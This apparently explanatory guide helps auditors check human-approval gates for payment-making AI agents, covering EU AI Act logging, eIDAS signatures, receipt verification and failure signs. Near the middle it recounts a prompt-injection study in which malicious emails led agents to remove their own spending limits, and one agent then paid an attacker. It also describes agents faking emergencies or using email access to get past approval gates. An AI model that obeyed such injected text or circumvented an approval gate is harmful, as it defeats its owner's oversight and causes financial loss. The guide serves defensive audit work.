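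Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Other high-risk systems may therefore be able to comply with Article 12 without recording who approved an action. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, wrongly lists similar items as if they applied to every high-risk system. The same notes say that firms using these systems must keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for a firm that is audited once a year.

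*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from how people delegate tasks and carry out oversight, which these logs don't record.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union changed the dates in July 2026, and they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

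An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't a high-risk system. Dana's firm is more likely to need her approval because of payment law, a contract with its bank or its own policy, so the auditor should start by reading whichever applies.

Regulators also haven't settled how to test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. The Commission is supposed to issue guidelines, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has one that covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. A checklist is cheap, but a gate could pass it even if its approvers, like Anthropic's testers, refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

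### Sole control under eIDAS

EU lawmakers faced a similar problem when they had to decide which electronic signatures deserve legal weight. Under Article 26 of eIDAS, the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification, an "advanced" signature must meet four conditions:

- It has a unique link to the signer.
- It can identify the signer.
- The signer can, with a high level of confidence, keep the signing key under their sole control.
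- Any later change to the signed data is detectable.

A "qualified" signature, which also needs a special certificate and device, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

The third condition comes close to keeping the key out of the agent's reach, and the fourth covers changes to the payment. But the article doesn't require the signature to be fresh or usable only once, or the device to display what the person is signing. The third condition also requires only that Dana be able to keep her key to herself, so she could still choose to give it to her agent. The strong guarantee that Breckenridge and colleagues define requires a key that she can't give away.

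Companies can also interpret the conditions loosely. Signaturit, which sells electronic signatures, says it meets the first condition by sending the document to the signer's email address. That made more sense before people let AI agents read their email. An auditor therefore can't tell from the word "advanced" on a vendor's certificate whether Dana's agent could have signed.

### What an approval receipt contains

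A receipt is a record that lets an outsider check an approval later. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for one. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard and expires on 7 January 2027, and Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops the system it describes. It is still useful to an auditor because Schrock is unusually frank about what a receipt can't show.

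For Dana's payment, the main fields would be these:

| Field | Contents | What the auditor can't confirm from it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and its hash | The full payment order and its SHA-256 digest | Whether Dana's screen displayed that order |
| Policy version | The digest of the approval rules in force | Whether the rules were sensible |
| Approver's key | The key's identifier, with proof that the firm's directory lists it under Dana's name | Whether the key is really hers |
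| Attestation | A letter for the type of key: A for a key bound to a device, B for one in software, C for one that the gate's operator holds | Whether anyone checked the manufacturer's attestation at enrolment |
| Nonce | A random value of at least 128 bits | Whether the service refused to accept it twice |
| Times | When the request began and expires, when Dana signed, and when the payment ran | When she actually signed |

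The policy version matters if the firm changes its rules. Suppose it raises the limit above which payments need two approvers. Without the digest, it could later claim that the higher limit already applied when Dana approved a payment alone.

Dana's signature covers the start and expiry of the request but not the time of signing, so the auditor has to trust whoever recorded that time. However, the signed data include the hash of the previous receipt in the operator's log. Nobody could have known that hash before the receipt existed, so Dana must have signed after it. If an independent witness later signs a state of the log that includes Dana's receipt, she must have signed before the witness did.

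### What an auditor can verify offline

Given the receipt, the log's public key and a trusted copy of the directory's digest, the auditor can do the following without contacting the operator:

1. Recompute the hash of the payment order and compare it with the one in the receipt.
2. Confirm that each approver's signed request contains that hash and the policy version.
3. Check each signature, and confirm that the key was valid when the request began.
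4. Confirm that enough different people approved and that the agent wasn't one of them.
5. Check that the receipt is in the log.
6. Check that the approval and the payment both fell within the permitted period.

The fifth step uses a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes the receipts in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. Changing any receipt changes the root, and a short list of hashes is enough to link any receipt to the root. Schrock's example log has 90,210 receipts, and the list needs at most 17 hashes because $2^{17}$ is 131,072, which is more than the number of receipts.

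These checks show that the approval was valid when the payment ran. To find out whether the firm revoked Dana's key an hour later, or whether the operator gives different versions of the log to different people, the auditor needs to go online and compare the log with copies that others hold.

The directory is a more serious weakness. An operator who controls it can't forge Dana's signature but can register another key under her name, and every step above would then succeed. Schrock therefore requires either that the firm control the directory's signing key or that an administrator or existing approvers at the firm sign each new entry. Otherwise, verifiers have to treat the receipt as the operator's own claim. The draft's reference software doesn't apply this rule yet, so the auditor has to find out who holds the directory's key.

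Some gates protect their records with a message authentication code (MAC) instead of a signature. A MAC uses the same secret to make and check the code, so anyone who can check the records can also rewrite them. Schrock bans MACs from everything an outsider has to verify. ASU, the approval service that Kodathala and colleagues built, produces receipts with passkey signatures but protects its audit log with a MAC, so the receipts are the better evidence. When the team replaced the passkey with a MAC in their formal model, the only main property that failed was non-repudiation, which means that a signer can't credibly deny having signed.

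Suppose Dana denies approving a payment of 48,000 euros. If she says her phone never signed the order, a valid receipt contradicts her, provided nobody else could register a key in her name. Kodathala and colleagues call this key-level non-repudiation. If she instead says her phone displayed 4,800 euros, she is disputing the consent-level claim, which the receipt doesn't settle.

Schrock calls a false display the gravest risk in the protocol, but also claims that a receipt lets an auditor detect any difference between what the screen displayed and what ran. That seems too strong, because the receipt records what Dana signed but not what her screen displayed. For high-value payments, the draft requires the policy digest to cover the template that turns the order into text, so the auditor can work out what the screen *should* have displayed.

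A perfect receipt also doesn't show that the gate can stop an unapproved payment. Schrock distinguishes three arrangements. In the strongest, the system that makes the payment checks the approval first. In the next, separate software between the agent and the payment system checks it, but whoever controls that software can bypass the check. In the weakest, payments go through with or without approval, and the receipts only serve as a record. Each receipt is supposed to state which arrangement applies, but the reference software doesn't do this yet either.

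Vendors may also describe their protocol as formally verified. This draft's proofs cover the rules for using up an approval and keeping approvers distinct, but not the directory, the log, or the link between the passkey and the request.

### Four designs for Dana's payment

The auditor can use the six questions about Dana's payment to compare gates. In the table, "proved" means the auditor can check the answer from signed evidence if she trusts the manufacturer. "Assumed" means the answer depends on a condition the evidence doesn't cover, and "unknown" means the gate gives her nothing useful. Both the laptop passkey and the two separate devices sign the digest of the payment.

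| Question | Emailed code | Passkey on her laptop | Attested phone app with fingerprint | Hardware device with its own screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the approval out of the agent's reach? | Unknown: the agent may read her email | Unknown: the agent may know her PIN | Proved | Proved |
| Does it cover this payment, now and once? | Assumed: only the service's records link the code to the payment | Proved, but single use assumed | Proved, but single use assumed | Proved, but single use assumed |
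| Did the screen show this payment? | Unknown | Unknown: the agent controls the screen | Assumed: the app and operating system are intact | Proved for the device's own screen |
| Did a living person act? | Unknown | Unknown: a PIN may have been enough | Proved, within the sensor's error rates | Assumed: a machine didn't press the button |
| Was it Dana? | Unknown | Unknown | Assumed: the phone holds only her fingerprints | Assumed: she was holding the device |
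| Did she judge the request? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **First evidence to request** | A list of programs that can read her mailbox | The passkey's registration record, including its attestation and backup flags | The key's attestation certificate | The record of who gave Dana the device and registered its key |

The last two columns rely on results that Breckenridge and colleagues proved for devices. The phone column describes an Android phone as of its last restart. On an iPhone, the "proved" answers about the agent's reach and the living person become "assumed", because the service can't verify that iOS is intact.

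An agent that can read its owner's email can bypass an approval gate that relies on emailed codes. Circle offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, and owners can change an agent's spending limit by entering an emailed code. Breckenridge and colleagues asked agents built on ten models to summarise an inbox containing malicious emails that described removing the limit as approved maintenance. With seven of the ten models, the agent removed its own limit in at least one of 50 runs. The attack never succeeded against the Claude models. In one complete run with another model, the agent then sent 1,000 dollars to the attacker. Circle has since warned customers not to give agents unrestricted access to the mailbox, but the gate still depends on customers following that advice.

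Of the two stronger designs, the phone gives better evidence of a living finger, and the hardware device gives better evidence of what was on the screen. If the firm mainly fears a false payment order, it should prefer the device. The phone's fingerprint check is more useful if colleagues tend to borrow one another's equipment.

Products that offer parts of this are already on sale. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) mentions Token's fingerprint authentication for agents, Proof's signed authorisation and Microsoft's agent security controls. An auditor would need to ask the same six questions about any of them.

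### Signs of a failing gate

The most useful test is to compare the bank's list of outgoing payments with the receipts. A payment without a receipt means that somebody or something got round the gate, and two payments with the same receipt mean that single use failed. The auditor should get the list directly from the bank and compare all of it. If five of 50,000 payments have no receipt, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including any of them:

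$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{300}{50{,}000}\right)^5 \approx 3\%.$$

Other signs show up in the approvals themselves:

- **Approvals faster than reading.** People read about 240 words a minute, so a 60-word request takes about 15 seconds. If half of Dana's approvals take two seconds, she isn't reading them. The auditor should find out which clock produced the times, since the signature doesn't cover them.
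- **No refusals.** Schrock describes a gate that never denies anything as "either perfectly upstream-filtered or ceremonial". The draft requires approvers to sign refusals too, so an auditor can count them. Planted test requests, which Schrock also recommends in a similar form, can help distinguish the two cases.
- **One device for several people.** The same key under two names is an obvious warning. Two keys on one phone are harder to spot, because attestations often identify only the model. The auditor can compare the keys with the firm's list of phones and look for pairs of approvals that always arrive seconds apart.
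- **Heavy use of fallbacks.** The auditor should count texted codes, help-desk approvals and replacement phones, and add up the money that went through each. A route that handles 2% of payments could handle most of the large ones.
- **Payments just below the limit.** A cluster of payments at 990 euros, when approval starts at 1,000, suggests that an agent or an employee is splitting them.

None of these signs is conclusive. Dana may approve a rent payment in two seconds because she has just checked it with the landlord.

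The auditor should also try to get past the gate on a test copy of the system. She can submit a payment without approval, change the account number after approval, use one approval twice, and restore a backup from before the payment. She should then ask the help desk for a new phone using only Dana's mailbox. If any of these attempts works, a year of valid receipts is weak evidence that the gate is secure.

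### When nobody can approve

A strict gate can stop payments that everyone wants to make. Dana may be on a flight when a supplier threatens to halt deliveries, and in Schrock's example a request expires after 15 minutes. If she has lost her phone, she has to enrol a new one before she can approve a payment.

The usual remedy is to have more eligible approvers. Suppose a payment needs two people, each of whom is reachable in time with probability $p = 0.9$, independently of the others. If the firm has only two approvers, both are reachable $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the time. With a third, at least two are reachable with probability

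$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 97.2\%.$$

Adding a third approver also makes it more likely that a harmful request is approved. If each person wrongly approves such a request with probability 0.2, the same formula gives a 10.4% chance that at least two of the three do so, compared with 4% when there are only two approvers. The firm can avoid part of this increase by sending requests to the third person only when one of the others is away, as long as the agent can't decide who counts as away. The calculation also overestimates availability during holidays, when all three may be unreachable at once.

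Some firms will also want an emergency override. It lets an action run without the normal approval, so it needs as much protection as any other fallback. In the AI Act, however, overriding means that a person rejects the system's output. Article 14 also requires a way to stop the system. Stopping should be easy, so Dana shouldn't have to find her hardware wallet before she can halt the agent.

Emergencies are also easy to fake. An agent that can declare one, or persuade a tired help-desk employee that one exists, doesn't need to attack Dana's phone. The firm should decide in advance who can declare an emergency, and exclude both the agent and whoever wants the payment. Two directors could keep spare confirmation devices, enrolled as carefully as Dana's, in a safe. The service could limit emergency payments to known suppliers and a fixed total, switch the override off after a few hours, and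 notify Dana and the auditor whenever someone uses it.

The auditor should read the record of every use of the emergency override. An override that the organisation uses at the end of every month isn't for emergencies, and usually means that the ordinary gate has too few approvers. In some cases, such as a hospital system that has to act within seconds, waiting for approval could do more harm than a wrong action. The organisation may then reasonably let the agent act first and have a person review the action afterwards, but the auditor should record that no human approved it beforehand.
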